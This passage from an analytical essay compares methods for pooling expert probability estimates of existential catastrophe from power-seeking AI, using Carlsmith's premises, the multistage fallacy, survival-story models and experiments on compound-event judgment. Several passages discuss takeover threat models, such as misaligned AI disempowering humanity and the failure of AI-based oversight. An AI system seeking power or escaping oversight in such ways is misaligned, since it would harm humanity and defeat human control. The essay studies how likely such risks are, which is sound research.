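Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, merged several of Carlsmith's premises. He gave 85% for timelines and 95% for a premise similar to Carlsmith's on alignment difficulty. Assuming both, he gave a single 95% for existential catastrophe from deployed systems that would seek power. These multiply to 77%, and he put his overall estimate above that.

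To include Soares in a six-column grid, an analyst would have to invent some of his answers. The analyst could spread his last 95% evenly over premises 4, 5 and 6, at 98.3% each, or put 95% on premise 4 and 100% on the other two. The second option gives the same total, but he would then count as certain about premises 5 and 6 when the odds are pooled. The analyst would also have to supply a number for incentives, which Soares didn't give. His 95% for alignment difficulty assumes only that APS systems are feasible, while everyone else's answer also assumes strong incentives to build them, so averaging his answer with theirs would combine probabilities for two different questions.

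The philosopher David Wallace gave probabilities for the first five premises (10%, 80%, 30%, 95% and 75%) but not for the sixth. These multiply to 1.7%, and his stated total is 2%. When pooling first, including his five answers changes the arithmetic result only from 5.6% to 5.5%. To multiply first, the analyst must either use Wallace's stated total or assume that Wallace considered premise 6 nearly certain.

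Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, skipped alignment difficulty and mostly gave bounds instead of exact estimates: above 99% for timelines, above 80% for high-impact failures, and far below 1% for disempowerment. Carlsmith's premises cover only catastrophes from misaligned AI, and this reviewer thought that framing neglects their connection to catastrophes from human misuse.

Even a complete row of six answers can leave out part of someone's opinion, which no method of pooling those answers can recover. Lifland's 30% matches his six answers exactly, but he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at roughly 35% to 40%. He thought people might deploy dangerous systems that don't even look attractive, in which case premise 3 could be false and the catastrophe could still happen. Carlsmith considered premises 2 and 3 the most likely to be false in a world where power-seeking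 AI causes a catastrophe anyway, perhaps because someone builds such a system out of scientific curiosity. He doubted that these routes made up more than about half of the risk.

Some premises also meant different things to different people. Expert 10 among the superforecasters gave two sets of answers, one for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them so that they would not distort the median. That row of the grid was already an average before pooling. Non-expert 8 answered "<.5% or 5%" to premise 6, and Non-expert 10 gave an overall answer of "20% or around 0%", so the analyst has to choose between a serious danger and almost none.

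Premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is the hardest to pool because it requires a value judgment, so two people who agree completely about what will happen can still give opposite answers. The superforecasters' answers in September 2022 ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Carlsmith regards the question as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, and gave this as a further reason not to defer to the group's 40%. Christian Tarsney, one of the nine reviewers, thought it plausible that in some disempowerment scenarios humans should have given the AI systems power voluntarily.

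Pooling the reviewers' stated totals lets an analyst include people who did not estimate every premise. All 12 reviewers gave a total, although Soares said only that it was above 77% and Anonymous 2 only that it was below 0.001%. The average of the 12 is at least 16.8%, compared with 13.6% for the nine who answered every premise. Leaving out the other three therefore lowers the average, mainly because Soares is one of them.

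Anonymous 2's estimate is given only as below 0.001%. Its exact value makes no practical difference to an average, but it matters for odds pooling. Reading the answer as 0.00001% instead of 0.001% would lower the pooled odds of the 12 totals by about a third, and nothing in the answer shows which reading is right.

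## Does splitting a catastrophe into stages make it look too unlikely?

Every pooled figure so far uses people's answers to the steps without correcting them. Some critics think those answers are predictably biased. They argue that if an analyst lists enough stages, people will give each one a middling probability, and the product will make almost anything look unlikely. This alleged error is called the multistage fallacy. The bias would be in the numbers that go into the grid, but its effect on a group's estimate also depends on whether those numbers are pooled or multiplied first.

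### Trump's six stages

In the standard example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through, from an early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5 to the sixth power is 1.6%.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's estimates for the two remaining stages implied 25%. Silver later conceded that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

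The gap between 25% and 75% is stronger evidence against Silver's 2% forecast than Trump's win, because the estimates for the later stages were supposed to assume that Trump had already done well. One surprising win does not refute a 2% forecast. Suppose Silver was right that Trump had only a 6.25% chance of passing the first four stages. Using the market's 75% for the other two raises the overall chance to 4.7%, three times what Silver's stages imply. The comparison isn't perfect, since the market's March estimate also reflected how Trump had passed the earlier stages and who was left in the race. But according to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose – or just data pundits?*, Trump's nomination was near-inevitable by early February.

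A forecaster can reach 50% for the first stage quite reasonably and still go wrong by repeating it. Imagine someone who can't tell whether Trump is a passing fad, with a 10% chance at every stage, or a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at every stage, and who considers the two equally likely. Trump's chance at the first stage is then 50%. If he passes, the probability that he is a strong candidate rises to 90%, so his chance at the second stage is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. It continues to rise:

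| Stage, given that Trump passed the earlier ones | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 to 6 | about 90% each |
| All six | 27% |

Once Trump has passed four stages, this forecaster gives him an 81% chance of passing the last two, close to the market's 75%. Assigning 50% to each of the six stages would give 1.6% overall, which is 17 times too low according to the forecaster's own beliefs.

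The forecaster's two views work like Aida's and Bjorn's forecasts, so a forecaster who fails to condition each stage on the earlier ones is in effect pooling the two views before multiplying.

### Three sources of low estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used Silver's forecast to explain how staged estimates go wrong. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's list and responds to each point.

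Yudkowsky mainly complained that people don't condition far enough. Some multiply probabilities that ignore the earlier stages. Others know they should assume the earlier stages have happened, but find it hard to imagine how much seeing them happen would change their opinions. Aida, for example, still answers 10% at step 6, apparently without updating on the five surprises before it.

People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they treat a stage as necessary when it is optional. Yudkowsky did not think this was critical to Silver's forecast, though he said he had often seen it elsewhere.

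The remaining problem is that people avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%. This puts a ceiling on the product, and the ceiling falls as the chain gets longer:

| Highest probability a person will give to any step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |

Someone who never assigns a stage more than 80% can't reach a total above 26% over six stages, however strong the case. Soares's total of 77%, spread evenly over six stages, would require almost 96% at each. Yudkowsky noted that a sceptic who wants a low answer also has a reason to list more stages.

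Splitting a step does no harm if people raise their probabilities enough to keep the product the same. A step with an 80% chance can become two steps with an 89.4% chance each. If people give 80% to each half instead, the product drops to 64%. People who have read research on overconfidence and try hard to avoid it are most at risk of this mistake. In March 2016, the market's 75% for Trump's nomination corresponded to something like an 80% chance that he would collect enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then survive the convention. Without a market to point to, a forecaster who wrote down those two numbers might have sounded reckless.

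Yudkowsky concluded that people should not use the method at all.

### In defence of stages

The product rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct probability that every stage happens. The total can be too low only if some of the estimates are too low or the chain leaves out other routes to catastrophe. The number of stages is therefore not an objection in itself, and a critic should be able to say which estimates are too low or which routes are missing.

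Carlsmith replied similarly to readers who criticized his method. He doubted that many people would accept his probabilities for the premises and object only to multiplying them, and he expected most of the disagreement to be about the premises. Lifland's answers fit that prediction. His total of 30% is almost six times Carlsmith's 5.1%, and the stage estimates show where the difference comes from. The two gave identical answers on timelines and on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Lifland gave higher probabilities for alignment difficulty (75% against 40%) and disempowerment (80% against 40%), which together account for a factor of 3.75. Differences on incentives and high-impact failures account for the rest.

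Carlsmith also argued that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things the claim requires. As a partial answer to the multistage objection, he added an appendix that restates his argument with fewer premises. Some of the versions there use the probability that a premise is false.

Merging several premises into one question can test whether splitting lowers the estimate. Carlsmith's last three answers (65%, 40% and 95%) multiply to 24.7%. Someone who gave those answers, but would give 50% if asked the three premises as a single question, is inconsistent, and the splitting may be the cause. Bates's check with four steps instead of six could not detect this, because Bates multiplied answers that people had already given. An analyst would have to ask people the merged question directly, ideally assigning them at random to the long or the short version.

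Kaufman had a personal reason to examine the objection, because Yudkowsky had described Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman's chain listed the things that could prevent revival.

He replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, the collapse of society and the failure of the company storing the body are closely related, so his figure for the company failing covered only cases where society survived. He had also tried to imagine the later steps properly. He thought it fairly unlikely that running a simulated person would be too expensive, because a civilisation able to scan a brain would probably have very cheap computers. But he accepted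 that nobody can fully absorb a series of imagined surprises, and considered this a reason to take staged predictions less seriously.

He saw only one realistic route to revival, scanning the brain and running it on a computer, and put physical revival below 0.1%. He conceded a version of the problem with middling answers. His first attempt had so many categories of "other" that they gave a combined 75% chance of failure, which he corrected in a later version. He also denied being a motivated sceptic. He wanted cryonics to work, had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up, and would have signed up if the total had reached it.

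Kaufman's more general point was that Yudkowsky had given only two examples, Silver's forecast and his own. He offered a third in which the method works. Businesses often predict how many website visitors will become customers by estimating the share who complete each step and multiplying those shares. Kaufman thought these predictions were fairly accurate, and much better than guessing the final share directly, but he gave no figures.

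That example supports the arithmetic more than it supports applying it to AI risk. A business can count the people who reached the payment page and see what share of them paid. That share is automatically conditional, because the count includes only people who completed the earlier steps. Nobody has observed a set of worlds in which the first four of Carlsmith's premises came true, so respondents have to imagine those worlds when they estimate the next premise, and Yudkowsky expects them to fail at this.

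Geopolitical forecasting is a closer comparison. A commenter on Carlsmith's report said that good forecasters often break questions down, although the longest chain they remembered using had four steps. People tend to overreact to suggestive events, for instance by raising their estimate of the probability of war too much after a border clash. Asking what else would have to happen usually lowers the estimate, which in such cases improves it.

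### All of the steps, or any of the routes?

Soares objected to the argument's structure as well as its numbers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he called the 5% "much too low". He also thought the 77% from his own three premises was slightly low, partly because of the multistage fallacy. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the two approaches. In Carlsmith's conjunctive model, the catastrophe happens only if all six conditions hold, while in the disjunctive model Soares set out in 2022, any one of several conditions is enough.

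Lifland raised a related concern in his review. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, where players look for positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, such a position would be a stable state in which nobody is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to ask how likely a particular system is to cause a disaster. Lifland worried that readers would then overlook how many developers all have to avoid causing a disaster. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a disastrous system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, but a reader who pictures a single developer might answer 5%.

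Lifland added that very high probabilities may be justified when safety requires every actor to behave well, but they feel overconfident to the person writing them down. Carlsmith agreed that the number of actors matters. He resisted asking about good outcomes in general, because a future can fall short of good for many reasons outside his subject, including human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted this but still thought it was important to ask which states would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe.

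A list of alternative routes has the opposite bias. Suppose someone names six routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance, assuming that the earlier ones on the list have not happened. The total is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If the person feels that anything below 10% would be overconfident, the total can't be lower than 47%, however weak the case for each route, and every further route raises it. The same reluctance to give extreme probabilities keeps a six-step chain at or below 53%. An analyst could test whether the framing affects the result by asking the same people for both a chain estimate and a list estimate.

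### Survival stories

A more recent model splits up survival instead of catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026), which was already circulating by early 2025, describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (cultural plateau). If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). These are the layers of the Swiss cheese model described earlier, and AI destroys humanity only if all four fail.

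Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four conditional chances of failure for several imaginary respondents:

| Respondent | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
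| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The middle columns give the chance that each layer succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. The optimist's risk estimate is 1/6,561 of the pessimist's, although the two differ by a factor of only nine on each layer. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success. They put this person's risk estimate at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 32%, because 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316.

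They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, keeping the risk below 5% requires a more than 75% chance that alignment or oversight works in the remaining cases. The journal version of the paper argues that this framing shifts the burden of proof, because stories of survival, like stories of destruction, seem speculative when people examine them one at a time.

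The new framing changes which answers seem modest, but the model is still a chain of steps ending in catastrophe. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 6.25% from four layers and 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises, only because the number of steps differs. The totals also cover different periods. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, while the survival stories have to hold for a few thousand years. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 86% over 2,000 years, so 50% for oversight is a much bolder answer than it seems.

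Grossi's commentary on the paper, *What are the odds?*, gives an example of failing to condition. Some oversight methods would use AI systems to watch other AI systems, and these work only if the watchers are aligned. Suppose such methods account for half of the 50% chance that oversight works. If alignment has already failed, only the other 25% is left, so oversight fails 75% of the time and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third of the 50% depends on alignment and another third on a successful ban, only 16.7% is left and the risk is 10.4%. The first change is a 50% increase, though Grossi describes it as roughly 33%.

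These figures depend on treating the kinds of oversight as equally likely, which Grossi admits is controversial. The direction of the error is easier to accept. Someone who thinks about oversight in general and writes 50% hasn't yet imagined a world in which alignment has failed, and in this model that leads them to underestimate the chance of destruction.

How a layer failed can matter too. Grossi imagines that an alarming accident leads to a near-ban on AI research. Funding dries up, but someone eventually builds a powerful system anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself. Oversight would then be weaker than without the near-ban, because the people responsible for it would have fallen behind.

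Grossi also considers adding a fifth layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of. If this layer has a 50% chance of failing, the risk halves to 3.1%. If it turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi takes this as evidence that there is no sensible way to assign the unknown stories a number. The calculation is also a clear example of the multistage fallacy, because finding out that the layer has four parts is no reason to trust it more. To keep the layer's overall chance of failing at 50%, each part would need an 84% chance of failing.

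Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, proposes using both framings. Survival stories give an upper bound on the risk because they may omit ways of surviving, such as many misaligned AI systems preventing one another from taking over. Arguments for catastrophe, such as Carlsmith's, give a lower bound because they may omit ways a catastrophe could happen. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Dung doesn't think a catch-all layer solves the problem, since nobody can judge the probability of stories they haven't imagined.

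In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accepted in principle that their total is an upper bound, but doubted that it is much too high. They compared estimating it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. Illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter are not the only reasons the friend might stay away, but if the friend does, the reason is probably one of them.

Both bounds assume accurate answers. If people avoid extreme probabilities, the estimated probability of a chain of failures will be too low whichever framing is used. Someone who believes that each of the four layers has a 95% chance of failing should report a risk of 81%. If 95% feels overconfident and the person writes 85% for each layer, the result is 52%, so the supposed upper bound is well below the risk they believe in.

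### How people judge compound events

Asking for the probability of a catastrophe directly, instead of splitting it into stages, may also bias the estimate. Experiments on compound events suggest that direct estimates tend to be too high for conjunctions, where several events must all happen.

Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices implied that they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases, they judged the compound event to be closer in probability to its components than it was.

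Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured how much people overestimate the chance of two events both happening. In their first experiment, 29 students at the University of Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, each with its own mixture of solid and striped marbles. The students then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, or particular kinds from two boxes at once, and could win a bonus for accuracy. On average, their estimates were about 3 to 4 percentage points too high for single draws and 17 to 18 points too high for pairs. More experience with the boxes did not reduce the error for pairs. In about half of their answers, the students rated a pair as more likely than one of its two parts, which is impossible.

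Most of the students whose answers were consistent enough to analyse seemed to average the two probabilities instead of multiplying them, giving more weight to the lower one. For example, averaging 50% and 80% with weights of 80% and 20% gives 56%, but the correct answer is 40%. For independent events with chances between 0% and 100%, this method always gives too high a result, because the product is lower than both probabilities and an average never is.

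A second experiment with 41 students tested whether the difficulty came from having to keep the numbers in mind. One group could see their own estimates for the single boxes while judging the pairs, and the other could not. Seeing the numbers cut the average overestimate from 20 percentage points to 8. Even then, averaging predicted the answers of 10 of the 20 students who could see their estimates better than multiplying did.

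People make a similar error with disjunctions. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found in two studies that people very often judged "A or B" to be less likely than A or B alone. That is also impossible, and the pattern again suggested averaging. But Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another, and concluded that people use different strategies.

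Whether a direct estimate of catastrophe is too high or too low may therefore depend on how the respondent pictures it. Respondents will probably overestimate its probability if they picture six things that all have to go wrong, and underestimate it if they picture many possible failures, any one of which would be enough.

The marble experiments are weaker evidence about how well people estimate the individual steps. The students had seen the marbles, and the draws from different boxes were independent. Estimating the probability of disempowerment given four earlier developments is a different task, and accuracy about single boxes is no evidence that people can do it.

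### Shading in each order

Suppose people write lower probabilities than they believe because high ones feel overconfident. If everyone does this to the same degree, neither multiplying first nor pooling first corrects the bias, and comparing the two results can't reveal it. For example, if everyone writes nine tenths of the probability they believe at each of six steps, each person's total falls to 53% of what it should be. Averages, medians and raw geometric means shrink in proportion to the answers, so the pooled result also falls to 53% of its proper value in both orders, and the ratio between the orders stays the same. Odds pooling doesn't shrink in exact proportion, but its result also falls in both orders.

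The order of multiplying and pooling starts to matter when only some people shade their estimates. If ten people all believe that each of six steps has a 95% chance, they all believe the total is 73.5%. But if eight of them write 95% for each step and two cautious ones write 50%, the cautious two end up with totals of 1.6%.

| Pooling rule | Multiply first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pooling | 59.1% | 40.5% |
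| Odds pooling | 49.7% | 58.1% |
| Raw geometric pooling | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Median | 73.5% | 73.5% |

Without the shading, every figure in the table would be 73.5%. Under odds pooling, the shading lowers the estimate more when we multiply first, just as Thorstad's low answers had more influence in that order. The two cautious people cut the pooled odds by almost two thirds.

With arithmetic pooling, the advantage switches to multiplying first, because the cautious pair can then lower the average by at most a fifth, however low their totals are. If the analyst pools first, the pair lowers the average at every step from 95% to 86%, and these reductions compound. Raw geometric pooling gives the same result in either order, and that result is the lowest in the table. The pair has no effect on the median, though it would fall to 1.6% if six of the ten were cautious.

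The calculation would be the same if the two people sincerely believed 50%. A rule that limits the effect of shading also limits the effect of honest scepticism, and a reader can't tell from the grid of answers which of the two it contains.

Asking people directly for the total probability can help to separate sincere sceptics from those who were only being cautious. A sincere sceptic should answer near 1.6%, while someone who was only being cautious might say 70%. But, as with Bates's survey, each person's direct answer has to be compared with the product of their own stage estimates, because a comparison of pooled figures would again depend on whether the estimates were multiplied or pooled first.

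Comparing pooled figures can make a group look inconsistent even when each member is consistent. Cora's chain multiplies to 1% and Dan's to 49%. If they give exactly those totals when asked directly, pooling the odds of their direct answers gives 9%. Pooling the odds at each step and then multiplying gives 25%, almost three times as much.

Pooling can hide a real inconsistency just as easily. Suppose Cora answers the direct question with 3.3% and Dan with 76.5%, each well above the product of their own step estimates. The odds pool of those answers is 25%, the same as the product of the pooled steps, so the group looks consistent even though neither member is.

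Direct estimates of the total are also informative only if people don't calculate them from the steps. Letting respondents see their step estimates would probably reduce the tendency to average, as it did in the marble experiment. But if someone multiplies the six numbers, their total will match the product exactly, even if they set the step estimates too low. Most of the superforecasters' stated totals in September 2022 agreed with their products after rounding, so those totals can't show whether the step estimates were too low. An analyst who wants an independent check could ask for the total before showing anyone the steps.

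## Which order should an analyst use?

In research on energy technology, Baker and Olaleye (2013) compared the two orders directly in *Combining Experts*. They found that pooling the experts' estimates before recomposing the separate quantities leads to smaller errors with less variance. The differences could be quite small on average in their simulation, but with real data they could be large enough to matter for individual decisions.

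The finding depends on why experts' answers to different steps are correlated. It holds if the cause is something like habitual optimism. If the experts instead have competing views of the world and one of those views is right, multiplying first is better.

### When the differences between experts are errors

Olaleye (2013) explains the reasoning for arithmetic pooling with equal weights in *Effects of Different Methods of Aggregation of Probabilities*, a master's thesis connected with the joint paper. He treats each answer as the true probability plus an error, and defines the true probability as what the whole expert community would believe if it could avoid all biases and errors. Part of an expert's error can be the same at each step. For instance, someone who is too hopeful about a technology may overrate its chances at every step.

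Take a two-step chain with true probabilities p and q. Expert i answers p + uᵢ to the first step and q + vᵢ to the second. The errors average zero over all the experts an analyst might have asked, but the two errors of any one expert have covariance c. Averaging the products of n experts gives

multiply first = pq + pv̄ + qū + average of uᵢvᵢ

where ū and v̄ are the group's average errors at the two steps. Multiplying the averages gives

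pool first = pq + pv̄ + qū + ūv̄

The two results differ only in the last term. When the analyst multiplies first, that term averages c, however many experts there are. When the analyst pools first, it is the average of n² products, each multiplying one expert's error at the first step by an expert's error at the second, whether the same expert or another. If experts err independently, the products that involve two different experts average zero. The n products that involve a single expert average c, so the whole term averages c/n.

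Suppose the true probability of each of two steps is 50%, and each expert is equally likely to overestimate both by 20 percentage points or underestimate both by 20 points. Then c is 0.04. The correct overall probability is 25%, but multiplying first gives 29% on average, and adding more experts doesn't lower that average. Pooling first gives 25.8% on average with five experts and 25.2% with 20.

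The bias grows with the length of the chain. With six such steps, the correct total is 1.6%. Five experts' answers give an average of 5.9% if the analyst multiplies first and 2.4% if the analyst pools first.

Pooling first also reduces random variation. Even when c is zero, multiplying first makes the variance of the last term n times larger.

Olaleye tested the model by simulating five experts and two steps a million times for each setting, drawing the true probabilities at random between 0% and 100%. The table shows four of the settings. Errors are in percentage points, and the correlation is between the same expert's errors at the two steps.

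| Standard deviation of errors | Correlation | Average error, multiply first | Average error, pool first | Average size of error, multiply first | Average size of error, pool first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 25.1 | 17.2 |
| 20 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −0.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The average error is about five times larger when multiplying first, as expected from the formula for five experts. But the typical size of an error hardly changes in the first two rows, because most of it comes from pv̄ + qū, which is the same in both orders. In the settings Olaleye reports for this version, multiplying first was closer to the truth in 27% to 46% of runs. Pooling first is therefore a better policy under this model, but it will often do worse in individual cases.

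Some simulated answers fell below 0% or above 100%. Olaleye ran two more versions to prevent this, one that cut off impossible answers and one that added the errors on the log-odds scale. Both gave similar results.

The advantage of pooling first shrinks if experts make the same mistakes. Let d be the covariance between one expert's error at the first step and a different expert's error at the second. The bias from pooling first is [c + (n − 1)d]/n. If c is 0.04, d is 0.02 and there are five experts, the bias is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if d is 0. If d equals c, both orders have the same bias.

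Olaleye's simulation includes errors that experts share at one step, but it draws those errors afresh for the next step, so it leaves out any optimism or pessimism that affects a whole field's estimates throughout the chain. That omission matters for AI risk, where many respondents have read the same reports and taken part in the same debates. Bates, for example, recruited all 42 respondents from three overlapping online communities. Pooling their answers first can't remove optimism or pessimism that they share.

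### What happened with real experts

For the real data, Olaleye used earlier studies in which experts estimated the chances of clearing the technical hurdles facing solar, nuclear and carbon capture technologies. The answers on inorganic solar cells with low research funding look much like those in an AI risk survey:

| Expert | Hurdle 1 | Hurdle 2 | Hurdle 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 64% |
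| 2 | 90% | 90% | 20% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average | 60% | 66.7% | 36.7% | 26.8% |

Multiplying first gives 26.8%, and pooling first gives 14.7%. Expert 3 answered exactly as the invented Aida did.

Olaleye recalculated 21 combinations of technology, funding and success level. Multiplying first gave the higher figure in ten, pooling first gave the higher figure in ten, and the two tied in one. For third-generation solar cells, where no expert was consistently hopeful or doubtful, pooling first gave 9% and multiplying first gave 2%.

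The effect can reverse when any one of several methods is enough for success, as with carbon capture after combustion. Experts assessed four methods, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed. All four must fail for the effort to fail, so the probabilities to multiply are those of failure. If experts who think one method is more likely to fail tend to think the same of the others, multiplying first raises the probability that all four fail and so lowers the probability of success. With high funding, the probability of success was 79% when multiplying first and 93% when pooling first.

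A risk model that lists alternative routes to catastrophe would behave the same way. Suppose one person gives each of two routes a 10% chance and another gives each 90%. Both people's estimates for the second route assume that the first has not led to catastrophe. Their total risks are 19% and 99%, which average 59%. Pooling first gives each route 50%, for a total risk of 75%.

Olaleye then put both sets of probabilities into a model that chooses which research to fund to minimise the expected cost of climate damage and of cutting emissions. The two sets led to different best choices at four of the 13 budgets tested. At a budget of $600 million, the choice based on the multiply-first probabilities raised expected costs by $13.3 billion. That is about 0.1% of the total cost of $13.1 trillion, but 22 times the research budget.

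This calculation can't show which order is more accurate, because it measures the loss using the pool-first probabilities. Olaleye also didn't compare either set of probabilities with how the technologies turned out. The real data show that the choice of order matters, but the argument for pooling first comes from the error model.

### When the differences are rival pictures of the world

Olaleye identified optimists and pessimists by comparing each expert's answers with the group's average at the same hurdle, which was taken as the true probability. This treats every consistent departure from the group as a bias. But Expert 3 may have given low answers about inorganic solar cells because the technology had a deep flaw that the other two had missed. The low answers would then belong together because the same flaw explains them all.

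In the earlier example, one expert gives 70% to each of two steps and another gives 30% to each. Suppose the analyst thinks that one of them is right but has no idea which. The total is then equally likely to be 49% or 9%, so the overall probability is the average, 29%, which is the result of multiplying first. Pooling first gives 25%, which would be correct if both steps had a 50% chance and the experts had erred in opposite directions.

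The extra four points are the covariance. If the estimates differ because of error, these points are a bias. If they differ because of rival pictures of the risk, the points arise because passing the first step would be evidence for the more pessimistic picture. Arithmetic pooling of whole chains includes that evidence automatically, because the weights change along the chain, as shown earlier.

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, gives an example of what an analyst loses by not seeing each expert's whole chain of estimates. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one. Bob is certain of a severe outbreak. When both learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain it is mild and Bob remains certain it is severe. An analyst who sees only these updated opinions has no reason to favour either expert. With the original forecasts,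 the analyst would also know that Alice gave an outbreak only a 10% chance, and should trust her less about its severity.

Yang uses the example to argue against external Bayesianity, the property that makes joint geometric pooling give the same result whether experts pool their estimates before or after updating on shared news. Yang would require the two orders to match only when the experts had agreed on the probability of every possibility that the news rules out. With some further conditions on how a decision-maker ranks options, this weaker requirement leads to arithmetic pooling. The example is about learning from events rather than multiplying steps, but answers to the later steps of a chain leave out the same information unless the analyst keeps them with the earlier answers.

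### The order depends on the pooling rule too

The same two interpretations apply to odds pooling. Suppose half of a large group answers 70% to each of six steps and the other half answers 30%.

| Pooling rule | Multiply first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pooling | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Odds pooling | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If everyone is making errors around a true value of 50%, the correct figure is 1.6%, and pooling first produces it under either rule. If instead one half of the group is right and the other is wrong, and each half is equally likely to be the right one, only arithmetic pooling of whole chains produces the correct figure of 5.9%.

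Multiplying first and then pooling the odds gives 1.0%, which neither interpretation supports. That method would make sense if people's errors were balanced on the log-odds scale of the *total*, as they might be if everyone judged the total directly. When people judge the steps and an analyst multiplies them, errors that balance at each step no longer balance in the totals. Bates's 2.3% for the real respondents and 1.6% for the synthetic forecasts both come from this method, which is a reason to doubt them whether or not the respondents were biased.

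If an analyst is unsure which interpretation is right, the overall probability is an average of the two answers, weighted by how likely each interpretation is. With equal weights, the overall probability in the example is 3.7%.

Respondents' reasons are the most useful evidence for setting those weights, because they show whether a low answer comes from an argument about AI or from a general reluctance to write high numbers. An analyst could also ask respondents unrelated questions with known answers. If the people who give low probabilities for AI catastrophe also give probabilities that are too low on those questions, habit probably explains much of the covariance.

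Carlsmith's reviewers explained their answers at length, and the two who differ most from the rest, Thorstad and Kokotajlo, gave substantive reasons. This favours treating at least part of the covariance as information, so multiplying each reviewer's estimates and then taking the arithmetic mean of the products is a sensible headline method for that group. When a survey records only numbers, an analyst has no comparable reason to prefer either order.

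### Premises and conclusions

The choice resembles an older question in the theory of group judgment: whether a group should settle the premises of an argument or vote directly on its conclusion. Dietrich and List (2017) develop the premise-based approach for probabilities in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. The group first gives a probability to each basic event, or premise, using only its members' probabilities for that event. These figures then constrain the group's probabilities for everything else.

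In one example, a group pools its members' opinions about rain and about heat. To get the probability of both together, it also needs an estimate of how strongly the two are correlated. The group can get this estimate from an outside source or by pooling the correlations in its members' forecasts.

Dietrich and List argue that people's opinions about basic events shape their opinions about complex ones, not the other way round. If so, opinions about complex events add no relevant information about the basic ones. They also see value in a group reasoning from premises to conclusions as a rational individual would. They prove that, if the premises have certain logical connections, a group can preserve unanimous opinions only by averaging its members' opinions on every premise with the same weights.

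Pooling first is a similar approach, but the steps in a conditional chain differ from rain and heat because each estimate is already conditional on the earlier steps. Pooling first therefore keeps the dependence that each person sees between the steps. It loses the further dependence that comes from not knowing whose view is right, which a correlation estimate like the one for rain and heat could restore.

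The result also depends on which events the analyst chooses as premises. The premises could be "step 1 happens", "steps 1 and 2 happen", and so on up to "all six steps happen". If the group averages its members' probabilities for each premise, its figure for the last one is the average of their overall probabilities, so this premise-based method is the same as multiplying first.

A conclusion-based method pools only the totals, so people need not accept the chain, answer every question or interpret each step the same way. A premise-based method can also use an incomplete set of answers, but everyone who answers a question must interpret it the same way.

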